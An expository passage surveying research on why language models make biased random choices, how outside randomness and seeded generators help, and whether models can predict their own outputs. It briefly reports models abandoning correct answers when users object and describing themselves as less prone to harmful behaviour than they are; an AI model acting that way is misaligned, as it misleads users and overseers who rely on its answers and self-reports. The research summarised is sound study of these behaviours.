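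### The order and wording of the prompt

Post-training can explain why a model strongly favours one answer, but the prompt often determines which one. When Gu and colleagues reordered five words, the favourites changed. In their test of a patrol program that had to choose one of four servers to inspect, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C in 70% of calls, server B in 30%, and almost never A or D. An attacker who knew this could attack D and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a fair random choice.

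The avoidance of A and D resembles people's reluctance to pick the ends of a range. But no single rule about position fits all the results, because the newer models in Foster's game nearly always chose the first option.

Prompt changes that carry meaning increase the variety of a model's answers much more than formatting changes do. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested this by having GPT-4o answer opinion surveys as fictional respondents. Varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the placement of the respondent's description raised the entropy of each respondent's answers by 0.60 bits, compared with 0.004 bits from varying only spaces, punctuation and an opening phrase.

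A model's skew on one fixed prompt can be far stronger than its skew across many versions of that prompt. Shuffling the options is an easy way to spread out a model's answers, but the resulting distribution won't necessarily match a particular target. Researchers don't yet know why reordering the options changes an answer that is otherwise almost certain.

### Why sampler settings cannot repair the skew

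Temperature changes how strongly a model prefers one answer over another, but it can't remove the preference. If one answer is r times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is r^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. This ratio is 1 only if the two answers were already equally likely at temperature 1.

In the earlier 1-to-10 example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of 7 from 60% to 42%. The probability of 3 rises from 20% to 24%, and the probabilities of 4 and 8 each rise from 10% to 17%. The number 7 is still about two and a half times as likely as 4, down from six times.

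The other six numbers stay at zero. A real model would give them some tiny probability, but this changes little. If each had a chance of one in 10,000, temperature 2 would raise it to about one in 200, still far below the one in ten of a fair choice.

Common sampling settings can make the skew worse. For Qwen3 models, Gu and colleagues started from the recommended temperature of 0.6. At that temperature, the example model would answer 7 about 79% of the time. Top-k and top-p sampling can only remove unlikely options, so they can't correct the model's underuse of some numbers.

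Gu and colleagues then varied temperature from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1, and top-k from 10 tokens to no limit, changing one setting at a time. For uniform targets, the p-values stayed close to zero throughout. For the normal distribution, the highest p-value was 7 × 10⁻⁸, at temperature 1.8. Qwen3-8B still favoured 5 and 7 at temperatures of both 0.2 and 2. West and Potts found that post-trained models remained more skewed than base models even after they used temperature to account for the difference in entropy.

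Correcting the skew on some prompts would take a much higher temperature than OpenAI's interface allows. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o's top two logits differed by between 3.75 and more than 16 when it chose between options with stated probabilities. A gap of 14 makes the first option about 1.2 million times as likely as the second. Turning that into a 70:30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

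### Knowing a distribution and sampling from it

A model can state the right distribution and still fail to sample from it. The same study gave GPT-4o five target distributions and asked for one answer per call. The average error was 0.52. Seven changes to the prompt, including worked examples, a warning about bias and a step-by-step sampling procedure, left the error between 0.43 and 0.52. When the researchers asked the model to write down the probabilities instead, the error was 0.03.

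Even when its answers were wrong, the model used the stated probabilities to find the most likely option, and then gave that option in every call. When one target gave options 1 and 5 a probability of one half each and excluded 2, 3 and 4, the model never chose an excluded option, but it chose option 1 every time. When another target changed from 70% A and 30% B to 30% A and 70% B, the model's answer changed from A to B.

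Describing these targets was easy because the prompt already contained the numbers. The study's survey experiment is a better test of knowledge because it used 100 questions from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, without telling the model how people had answered. GPT-4o's direct estimates of the public's answers had an average error of 0.22. When it answered as 100 fictional respondents, one at a time, the error of the combined answers was 0.46.

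Describing a random choice and making one require different output distributions. A model can describe a 70:30 split by writing "70%" with near certainty, but to sample from that split, it must give A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3 when it answers. Training that rewards one answer at a time does not encourage this, because a model gets the most reward by always repeating the best-rewarded answer. The researchers propose rewarding groups of answers for matching a distribution, but they have not tested this.

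### The same favourites in a judge's scores

Number preferences also affect tasks that don't involve randomness. Developers often use language models to score texts, and a model used this way may give certain scores too often, whatever the text. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tried to correct this bias using the model's own number preferences.

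They first asked the judge for random numbers on its scoring scale and read the probability P(y) of each number y. During scoring, they then added a correction to each number's logit:

corrected logit = l(y) + λ log(U(y) / P(y))

Here l(y) is the original logit, U(y) is the uniform probability, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a judge with a five-point scale picks 3 half the time when asked for a random number. With λ = 1, the correction multiplies the weight of a score of 3 by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 before the probabilities are rescaled.

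The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how closely the judges' scores matched the human ranking of the same items, with 100 being a perfect match. The corrected figures come from the version in which the request for random numbers included the scoring task.

| Scoring task | Average without correction | Average with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 61.9 | 71.5 |
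| Relatedness of two sentences | 56.3 | 61.7 |
| Coherence of a summary | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Helpfulness of an AI answer | 13.0 | 13.8 |

Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama, whose result rose from 7 to 47, while the average of the other four models rose from 75.5 to 77.6. An older correction method, which measures a judge's preferences by giving it an empty input, did slightly better on relatedness and helpfulness.

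The judges' favourites also sometimes differed from the typical human ones. Llama 3.1 leaned towards the highest score, although the same size of Llama 3.1 had avoided 1 and 5 in Coronado-Blázquez's Spanish prompts for a number from 1 to 5. The methods differ, since Coronado-Blázquez counted finished answers, while Asato and colleagues compared only the probabilities of number tokens. But favourites also changed with the scoring range and the task, so including the task in the request usually improved the correction.

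The method fails on the helpfulness task. Most of the judges gave a score of 3 too often, but 3 was not among their favourites when they picked random numbers, so the correction made a score of 3 even more likely.

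## Deciding to randomise and using randomness from outside

A poor random choice can have several causes. The patrol program, which must pick one of four servers to inspect, first has to recognise that an unpredictable choice is best. It then needs a source of randomness, either its own sampler or a number from elsewhere. If it receives a number, it must convert that number into a server so that each server has the right probability of being picked. Researchers have tested these skills separately, and the larger models are much better at converting a supplied number than at recognising when to randomise or producing randomness themselves.

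### Why a random choice can be best

In game theory, a player using a mixed strategy chooses only the probability of each action and leaves the action itself to chance. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the opponent wins if they differ.

Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability q. An opponent who always shows tails then wins with probability q, and one who always shows heads wins with probability 1 − q. An opponent who knows q will choose the move that wins more often, so the matcher can keep the opponent's chance of winning from exceeding 1/2 only by setting q to 1/2. The same reasoning applies to the opponent. When both players show heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

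Unequal prizes make the right probabilities harder to work out. In one version of the game Foster gave to models, the matcher chooses top or bottom and the opponent chooses left or right. The matcher earns $80 for top and left, $20 for bottom and right, and $10 otherwise. The opponent earns $10 for either of those pairs and $20 otherwise.

The matcher should choose top only half the time, even though the $80 prize seems a good reason to favour it. If the matcher chooses top with probability t, the opponent expects 10t + 20(1 − t) dollars from left and 20t + 10(1 − t) from right. These are equal only when t is 1/2. At any higher t, the opponent does best by always choosing right, and the matcher never gets the $80. Likewise, the opponent must choose left only one time in eight to make the matcher expect the same amount from top and bottom. So each player's probabilities depend on the other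 player's prizes.

All six models in the study got this wrong when they reasoned before answering, choosing top in 95% to 99.7% of replies in games with these prize ratios. People make the same mistake. In a 2001 experiment by the economists Goeree and Holt, 96% of participants chose top. An opponent who noticed the habit would always choose right, leaving the matcher with little more than $10 a round, compared with $18.75 at equilibrium.

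The models did somewhat better as the opponent. Most of them chose left less often when the top-left prize rose from $20 to $40, as they should. But they hardly reacted when it rose again to $80, although the equilibrium share of left choices falls from a quarter to an eighth.

### Recognising when to randomise

Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, had two copies of GPT-4o-mini play rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to choose each move a third of the time. In single games, the model chose rock 77% of the time, averaged over seven prompts. Adding an instruction to choose randomly raised the share of rock from 75% to 90%, and the share was still 87% when the prompt also explained that randomising was optimal.

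In repeated games, each copy saw the full history of moves. Over 100 rounds, the average shares were more even, at 40% rock, 43% paper and 17% scissors. But more experience didn't bring the copies closer to equilibrium. In one match of 1,000 rounds, the share of rock rose from 77% in the first 100 rounds to 89% in the rest. The copies tied in 80% of the 1,000 rounds, and one won 92 while the other won 104. With fair random play, each would have won about 333.

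A shared preference for rock would explain most of the ties. Two independent players who chose rock 87% of the time, paper 12% and scissors 1% would tie in 77% of rounds. Vidler and Walsh suggest that the copies may have been trying to avoid losses, but a tie earned no more than a loss in this game.

Results like these don't show whether a model failed to identify randomising as useful or identified it as useful but couldn't randomise. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separated these possibilities by supplying the random choices. In its game, based on an ancient Chinese story about a horse race, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, both players choose an unused horse at the same time, and the faster horse wins a point. If the speeds are equal, the players share the point.

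Yang calculated that choosing uniformly among the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Against a player who does this, the expected result of every strategy is a draw. Before each round, a program picked one of the model's remaining horses at random and showed it only to that model, which could use it or choose another. A model could therefore randomise just by accepting each suggestion.

Yang then measured whether the models' choices fitted deliberate randomising better than ignoring the suggestions. With seven horses left, choosing the suggested one counted 4.6 to 1 in favour of randomising, and choosing any other counted 2.5 to 1 against it. Each of five models from the first half of 2025 played ten tournaments against every model, including itself, under each of three prompts. One prompt told the horse-race story and encouraged clever play, one gave only the rules, and one stated that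 uniform random choice was the equilibrium.

The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, scored low under every prompt. Doubao kept using its fastest horses early and didn't adapt. The stronger models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) followed the suggestions much more when the prompt stated the equilibrium, especially against each other. Under the story prompt, o4-mini first guessed that random play was the equilibrium but doubted this in later rounds and looked for something more complex.

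The most helpful prompt stated the answer, so it tested whether models would follow the advice, not whether they could work it out. The stronger models also stopped randomising against weaker ones, but this may not be a mistake, because a player can win more against a predictable opponent by exploiting the pattern. Ten tournaments per pair are enough to suggest a difference between weak and strong models, but too few to estimate how often each would randomise.

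The way a problem is described can also hide the need to randomise. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) presented a game much like matching pennies as a business decision. A startup must sell either a luxury or an affordable product, and a larger company that wants to drive it out chooses between the same two products at the same time. The startup earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the choices match. Choosing luxury 60% of the time guarantees the startup an average of $6 million, whatever the larger company does.

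Models were far less likely to look for a mix like this than they were in the version about pennies, and instead tried to outguess the competitor. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the larger company would expect the startup to go for the $15 million and would block it, so the startup should choose luxury. A competitor that took the same reasoning one step further would also choose luxury, and the startup would earn nothing.

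### Producing the random choice

Models that do find the right probabilities usually can't follow them unaided. In another of Yang and Zhang's tests, a fragment of genetic material fits two genes, A and B, equally well. Earlier in the analysis, 1,000 fragments matched only A and 1,500 matched only B. To keep the totals in proportion, a model should assign the new fragment to A with probability 40%. All five models in this test worked that out, but they almost never chose A. When the researchers changed the counts so that A should be chosen more than half the time, the models almost always chose it.

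The same jump appears even in a very simple request. When asked to answer 1 with probability 49% and 0 otherwise, models answered 0 nearly every time. All eight models that Yang and Zhang tested switched from almost never answering 1 to almost always answering 1 as the stated probability of 1 passed 50%. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to 2 had almost no effect. The jump also overrode Gemini's preference for "sun" over "moon", which it showed when both had a probability of 50%. The model never chose "sun" at 49%, even when the prompt listed it first.

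Asking for two choices in one reply did not solve the problem. The first choice still followed the jump, and the second tended to compensate for the first, so at 49% the second answer was nearly always 1.

The patrol game of Gu and colleagues shows what such a failure can cost. The prompt told the model to select each of the four servers with equal probability, so it didn't have to discover the best strategy. Let p_A, p_B, p_C and p_D be the probabilities with which it inspects them. An attack on server A fails if the program inspects A, so it succeeds with probability 1 − p_A, and the same holds for the others. An attacker who knows the probabilities chooses the least inspected server:

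attacker's success rate = 1 − min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D)

The four probabilities add up to one, so the smallest is at most 1/4 and the attacker succeeds at least 75% of the time. The rate is exactly 75% only when all four probabilities are equal. Over 1,024 independent calls, Gemini 3 Flash allowed a success rate of 96.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash allowed 99.9%, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fair random choice would block one attack in four, while Gemini 3 Flash would block about one in 30 and the other two models about one in 1,000.

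An attacker who picks a server at random succeeds 75% of the time against any of these programs, because the four success rates always average 75%. Success above that rate comes from knowing the pattern.

### Converting a supplied number into a choice

Models do much better when they receive a random number and only have to use it. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the prompt gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and seven colours to choose from: red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black. The model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, one for each colour in order. Because 0.639 times 7 is about 4.47, the number falls in the fifth part, which belongs to purple.

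When options have unequal probabilities, each gets a part of the range from 0 to 1 whose length equals its probability. For example, if the options are "left" (0.2), "right" (0.4), "up" (0.3) and "down" (0.1), then "left" covers 0 to 0.2, "right" 0.2 to 0.6, "up" 0.6 to 0.9 and "down" 0.9 to 1. A random number of 0.639 therefore selects "up". A sampler uses the same method to turn a random draw into a token.

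For the normal distribution, the model has to find the value that has the supplied share of the distribution below it. For example, 0.025 corresponds to a point 1.96 standard deviations below the mean. This takes more arithmetic than dividing a line, and small models couldn't do it. The table gives p-values for Qwen3 models of different sizes. A value above 0.05 is a pass.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Digits 0 to 9 | Normal distribution |
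|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻²³² |
| 1.7 | 0.0002 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵ |
| 4 | 0.23 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The four larger models have the same p-value for digits, probably because they all converted the same supplied numbers correctly. Without a supplied number, the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models failed both tests by a very wide margin. So these models can do the arithmetic but lack a source of randomness.

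Models can work through a pseudorandom generator by hand. Such a program turns a starting number (the seed) into numbers that look random. For digits, Gu and colleagues used one that multiplies the seed by 1,103,515,245, adds 12,345 and keeps the remainder after division by 2,147,483,648. The answer is the last digit of that remainder. For example, a seed of 2 gives 59,559,187, so the digit is 7.

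When the prompt included the code and a seed but the models could not run the code, Qwen3-1.7B got the right digit 21% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Qwen3-4B got it right 93% of the time, Qwen3-8B 98% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. The models had trouble with a longer program for the normal distribution because its second step requires multiplying two very large numbers.

The method works only if each call gets a different seed. When models had to choose the seed, they chose some seeds more often than others, and the bias returned. Using the call number as the seed avoids this but makes the order of the digits partly predictable. In this generator, odd seeds always give even digits and even seeds always give odd ones, so consecutive seeds produce digits that alternate between odd and even.

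### Using the model's own text as a source of randomness

A model can also get more randomness out of its own sampler. When it answers a coin-flip request directly, a single token may decide the result, and one answer may have nearly all the probability. Writing a long, random-looking string takes many draws from the sampler, and each one adds some unpredictability. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, therefore tell the model to write a random string first and then calculate its answer from that string.

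A common method is to add up the characters' numerical codes and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options. For the string k7Q, the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, which could stand for tails.

Adding the codes of many characters makes their sum less biased towards odd or even. Suppose each character has an odd code with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The sum of n codes is then even with probability (1 + (−0.4)ⁿ)/2, which is 30% for one character, 49.5% for five and almost exactly 50% for ten. The characters a model writes aren't independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for dependent characters. Their result uses a more complex calculation and requires that no character be almost certain given the ones before it.

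They tested the method on five models. The table shows two of their targets: a coin with a 30% chance of heads, and a choice among nine words where one word has a 36% chance and the others have 8% each. The error is the share of probability that would have to move between answers to match the target, averaged over ten runs of 100 answers.

| Source of the choice | Coin, ordinary prompt | Coin, random string | Nine words, ordinary prompt | Nine words, random string |
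|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 6.2% | 63.8% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 10.8% | 63.3% | 22.2% |
| o4-mini | 28.0% | 13.1% | 23.0% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.6% | 4.5% | 60.9% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.2% | 4.3% | 45.8% | 13.7% |

A standard pseudorandom generator had errors of 4.0% on the coin and 12.8% on the nine words, purely from sampling noise. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which both write long reasoning, matched or came close to these error rates.

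The method made QwQ-32B slightly worse at flipping a fair coin. Of 1,000 strings that the model wrote for this task, 947 began with 7. This would have mattered little if the model had always used the whole string, but in 50 replies it used only the first character. In 45 of those 50 replies, the string began with 7, and 43 of the 45 came out as tails.

Longer strings help up to a point. DeepSeek-R1's error on the nine words was 45% with 8 characters and 14% with 24, but rose to 26% when the researchers asked for 128, probably because the model made more mistakes in the arithmetic. Small models often couldn't do the calculation reliably. For Qwen3-1.7B, the method improved results for the uneven coin but made those for the fair coin much worse.

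Misaki and Akiba also tested the method in rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns. Only the programs had access to the earlier moves. With the random string, the model roughly broke even in 100-game matches. It did worse when the prompt only told it to vary its moves according to the equilibrium, and it lost consistently when the prompt didn't tell it how to choose its moves.

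The method also makes open-ended answers more varied. On NoveltyBench, a test that counts how many of eight answers to the same request are meaningfully different, DeepSeek-R1's average rose from 4.7 to 6.2. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 gave only 5.6. The answers' usefulness score also rose, from 5.2 to 5.9.

Putting a fresh random string in the prompt worked nearly as well on NoveltyBench, with an average of 6.0. It also improved DeepSeek-R1's choices among options with set probabilities. When those probabilities were uneven, it helped less than a string the model generated itself.

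*Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that some frontier models can keep to very low rates of taking an action, and that they do so more reliably when they use randomness from outside the model.

### Correcting a biased choice by rejecting some proposals

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, combine outside randomness with the model's own choice. Their method, verbalized rejection sampling, adapts a standard statistical technique. An ordinary program proposes a value, and the model decides whether to accept it. If the model rejects it, the program proposes another.

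Suppose the target is to answer 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and the program proposes each value half the time. The model should accept every 0 but only three in seven of the 1s. Out of 14 proposals, it would accept on average seven 0s and three 1s, so 30% of the accepted values would be 1s.

The model still has to decide randomly whether to accept each 1, which models are bad at. But it needs no randomness for the 0s, so its errors have less effect on the result. If it accepts 1s ten percentage points too often or too rarely, the final share of 1s is off by only about five points.

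Xiao and colleagues collected 100 answers for each of 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average gap between the target and the actual share of 1s fell from 19.6 percentage points to 6.0. Most results for GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B also improved by more than half.

Part of the gain for Llama came from the wording. When the researchers always proposed a 1, so that the program added no randomness, the gap still fell to 11.7 points. But the model often calculated the acceptance probability incorrectly here. When the prompt made it use the correct formula, the gap was 18.3 points when the proposal was always 1 and 7.3 points when it was random. The random proposals therefore seem to matter more than the wording.

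The method depends on the model accepting some 1s and rejecting others. A model with the sharp jump that Yang and Zhang found would treat a three-in-seven chance as "never", reject every 1 and always end up with 0. It is usually simpler to have the program that flips the fair coin make the 30% choice itself.

### Random-number tools

Many models can now run code, so they could call a random-number generator instead of using these methods, but the generator may return the same number every time. This happened when Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run a short program that called a standard random-number function. The sandbox, the isolated environment in which the code ran, restarted for every call, probably with the same fixed seed, so the generator always began at the same point. Copies that needed to make different choices would all have received the same number.

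The researchers then told the models to take the seed from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro did this reliably, but the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes didn't. Even correct code can give matching results if several calls run at almost the same time. Gu and colleagues recommend a separate random-number tool that keeps its state between calls, so the model doesn't have to manage seeds.

Foster gave models a simpler tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The models could request up to four numbers per decision and were free to ignore them. With this tool, they followed stated probabilities closely, which they couldn't do without it. Yet most of them remained exploitable in the matching game, where they had to work out the probabilities themselves. A model can use the tool to make a 50:50 choice between top and bottom, but it must first recognise that it should.

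## Predicting one's own choice

When a model makes random choices without a tool, its answers follow patterns that an outsider can learn by counting the answers. The model might also be able to predict these patterns. Researchers study this self-prediction by asking a model how it would answer a prompt, then sending it that prompt in a separate conversation and comparing the two answers.

### Draws, distributions and recognition

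In the simplest task, the model predicts a single draw. It names a number, such as 7, and is right if it gives that number when later asked to choose one at random. In another task, the model states its whole output distribution, for example that it would answer 7 in 60% of calls and 3 in 20%, and researchers compare this with counts from many calls. Even a perfectly accurate distribution wouldn't let the model predict every draw.

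It is also harder for a model to describe its own distribution than a target distribution given in the prompt. If a model answers 7 in 97% of calls but predicts that it would pick each number 10% of the time, it has described a uniform distribution instead of its own.

Recognising one's own text is a separate skill, because the text already exists and the model only has to judge who wrote it. The evidence for this skill is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites one study in which models could partly tell their own text from that of other models and people, and another that found no consistent ability. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a less direct sign of recognition. When the post-trained Llama-3.1-70B read answers to 20 prompts, its next-token probabilities had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of four other models.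 The base model showed no such gap. The lower entropy doesn't mean the post-trained model can say which text is its own.

A single random number gives very little evidence of which model produced it. The example model from earlier answers 7 with probability 0.6, 3 with probability 0.2, and 4 and 8 with probability 0.1 each. If a second model had the same probabilities with 3 and 7 swapped, even a judge who knew both distributions could identify the source of one answer only 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

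### The limit on predicting a draw

For the example model, always predicting 7 is right 60% of the time, but predicting with a fresh draw is right only 42% of the time. The fresh draw is less accurate because it is sometimes 3, which is right only 20% of the time, or 4 or 8, which are each right only 10% of the time.

The limit on accuracy depends on the question. Researchers often ask about a property of the answer, such as whether it would be odd or even. The example model gives an odd number 80% of the time, so always predicting "odd" is right 80% of the time, while using a fresh draw as the prediction is right 68% of the time. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always predicting the most common outcome.

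At temperature 0 the model gives its most likely answer essentially every time, and the limit disappears. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used this setting for its main tests, so its accuracy figures for them measure how well a model predicts its most likely answer. It separately tested how well models predict their distribution of answers at temperature 1.

### Why "what would you pick?" differs from "pick"

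"Pick a number from 1 to 10" and "What number would you pick from 1 to 10?" are different prompts, so a model's output distributions for them can differ. They would have to differ for a model that predicted its own picks as well as possible, because its answers to the first prompt would vary, but it would always answer the second with its most common pick, 7.

A model may also reply to the second question without making a prediction. Before any special training, the models that Binder and colleagues tested refused about half of such hypothetical questions, for example by replying that a language model can't predict what it would have said.

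Asking about a property adds a step, because the model has to work out the answer it would give and then the property, without writing the answer down. Binder and colleagues suggest that models do this by self-simulation. For example, if a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" and is asked for the second letter, it could compute "Fuji" partway through the network and extract the "u" in later layers. The researchers asked about properties because a model could answer "What would your output be?" by simply responding to the quoted prompt.

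Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, show that asking a model to predict its choice instead of making it can change the answer a great deal. They gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas with two options and estimated how likely it was to choose each option after reasoning in writing. They then turned the reasoning off and asked the model either to choose or to predict its eventual choice. Its predictions matched the reasoned choices much more closely than its direct answers did.

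This doesn't prove that the model foresaw the result of its reasoning. In a similar test on Qwen3-32B, the prediction prompt made the model spread its attention more widely over the text. The researchers suspect that this makes the model analyze the dilemma more carefully, which could bring its predicted answer closer to the reasoned one without self-knowledge.

### Training models to predict themselves

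Binder and colleagues ran the founding experiment, on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They chose prompts that different models answer differently, such as naming the next animal in a list, finishing a sentence from Wikipedia or choosing between a short-term and a long-term gain. In a second prompt, they quoted the first and asked the model about a property of the answer it would give: its second character, whether it began with a vowel, whether it was an even number, or whether it favoured wealth. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

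Before fine-tuning, the models mostly did no better than a predictor that always names the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six sets of prompts and tested it on six other sets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, and it beat the simple predictor on some properties of its answers but not others, such as the third word.

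To check whether another model could learn equally well from these examples, the researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama, trained on GPT-4o's behaviour, reached 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

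The test at temperature 1 is the most relevant to random choice. For each of 1,000 prompts, the researchers collected 20 answers and 20 predictions and compared how often each outcome occurred. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character of its answer 70% of the time. On lists of animals, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after training on its own behaviour. Training a model on the other model's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3 points.

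The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, without probabilities, but the predictions also roughly matched how often the second and third most likely answers occurred. Llama's results were less clear on other properties, such as which of several options it would choose.

Predictions that matched the example model's distribution perfectly would be no more accurate than fresh draws from it. Always predicting 7 would be more accurate, but would not show how varied the model's answers are.

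The researchers also tested whether a model's predictions would change when its behaviour did. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, so it was not just recalling the earlier examples. GPT-4 gave a similar result, and GPT-3.5 a weaker one.

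Models failed to predict their own answers when those answers were long. They did no better than the simple predictor when asked to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of a reply, or whether a film review would be positive. This is consistent with self-simulation, because a network can't compute a whole story before writing its first token.

On some questions, a model predicted its own behaviour no better than another model did. After training, Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and GPT-4o predicted the same about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. The training also did not help models coordinate with their own copies. On an OpenAI test of this ability, GPT-4o scored −0.05 before training and 0 afterwards, which the researchers still describe as low.

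### Does a model have special access to itself?

Binder and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own behaviour, meaning that they can use information about themselves that no other model can get from the same training examples. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer a simpler explanation. A model's predictions tend to fit the behaviour of similar models, and every model is most similar to itself. Evidence of privileged access would have to show an advantage beyond the effect of this similarity.

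The researchers tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random values from which their training started. The researchers showed each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured which sentence it gave a higher probability. They also asked the model which sentence was better. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its stated judgments should match them better than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model.

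Models had no extra advantage in predicting themselves once the researchers accounted for similarity between models. Even within one model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25. The results were the same when models chose between two possible next words, including in nonsense sentences and random sequences of words, where neither choice is correct.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues also found little ability before such training. But the criticism of the earlier comparison is partly right, because GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways. A stricter test would be to train a near-identical version of Llama on Llama's behaviour and check whether Llama still predicted itself better. The test with changed behaviour doesn't settle the matter, since the altered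 GPT-4o also resembles itself more than it resembles its earlier version.

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts. But Lindsey doesn't think these results show that a model observes its own processing. Lindsey calls this ability to predict oneself "self-modelling" and reserves "introspection" for access to current internal states.

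Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a model and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. A model could pass this test without being able to predict which number it would pick.

Which explanation is right matters little when a model predicts a copy of itself. The two have the same network, so the predictor has any advantage that comes from resemblance or from special access.

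### Self-prediction in newer models

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions. Naphade and colleagues asked ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, to predict one of the first ten words of their own reply without reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 38% to 60%. Across all the study's tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.02). But the comparison did not account for how similar the models were, so Song and colleagues' explanation could also apply.

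*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their predictions about AI in general. It used nine tests of behaviour, including one that measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each behaviour occurred in different situations for nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and then asked the models to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 in the table would mean that the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly.

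| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
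| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the test questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The three frontier models were no more accurate about their own particular tendencies than the smaller ones. Answers about the model itself also understated harmful behaviour compared with answers about AI in general. This bias may not affect predictions of random numbers, because a preference for 7 is neither flattering nor embarrassing.

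A comparison with AI in general would be important when testing whether a model can predict its own choice, because many models favour 7. A model could correctly predict that it will answer 7 just by knowing how AI models usually behave. A better test would use a model with an unusual favourite, such as the one that preferred 1 when choosing from 1 to 100.

### Anticipating a choice without reporting it

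The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) includes early tests of self-prediction. According to Lindsey, several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, predicted their own outputs fairly well. In another of the dataset's tasks, which is closer to random choice, two decision rules fit a situation equally well, and the model must predict which one it would follow. All the models scored only slightly above chance.

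Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behavior. This raised its score from 26% to 41% on Predict Tokens, a task in the dataset that closely resembles their training questions, but only from 47% to 48% on the dataset as a whole.

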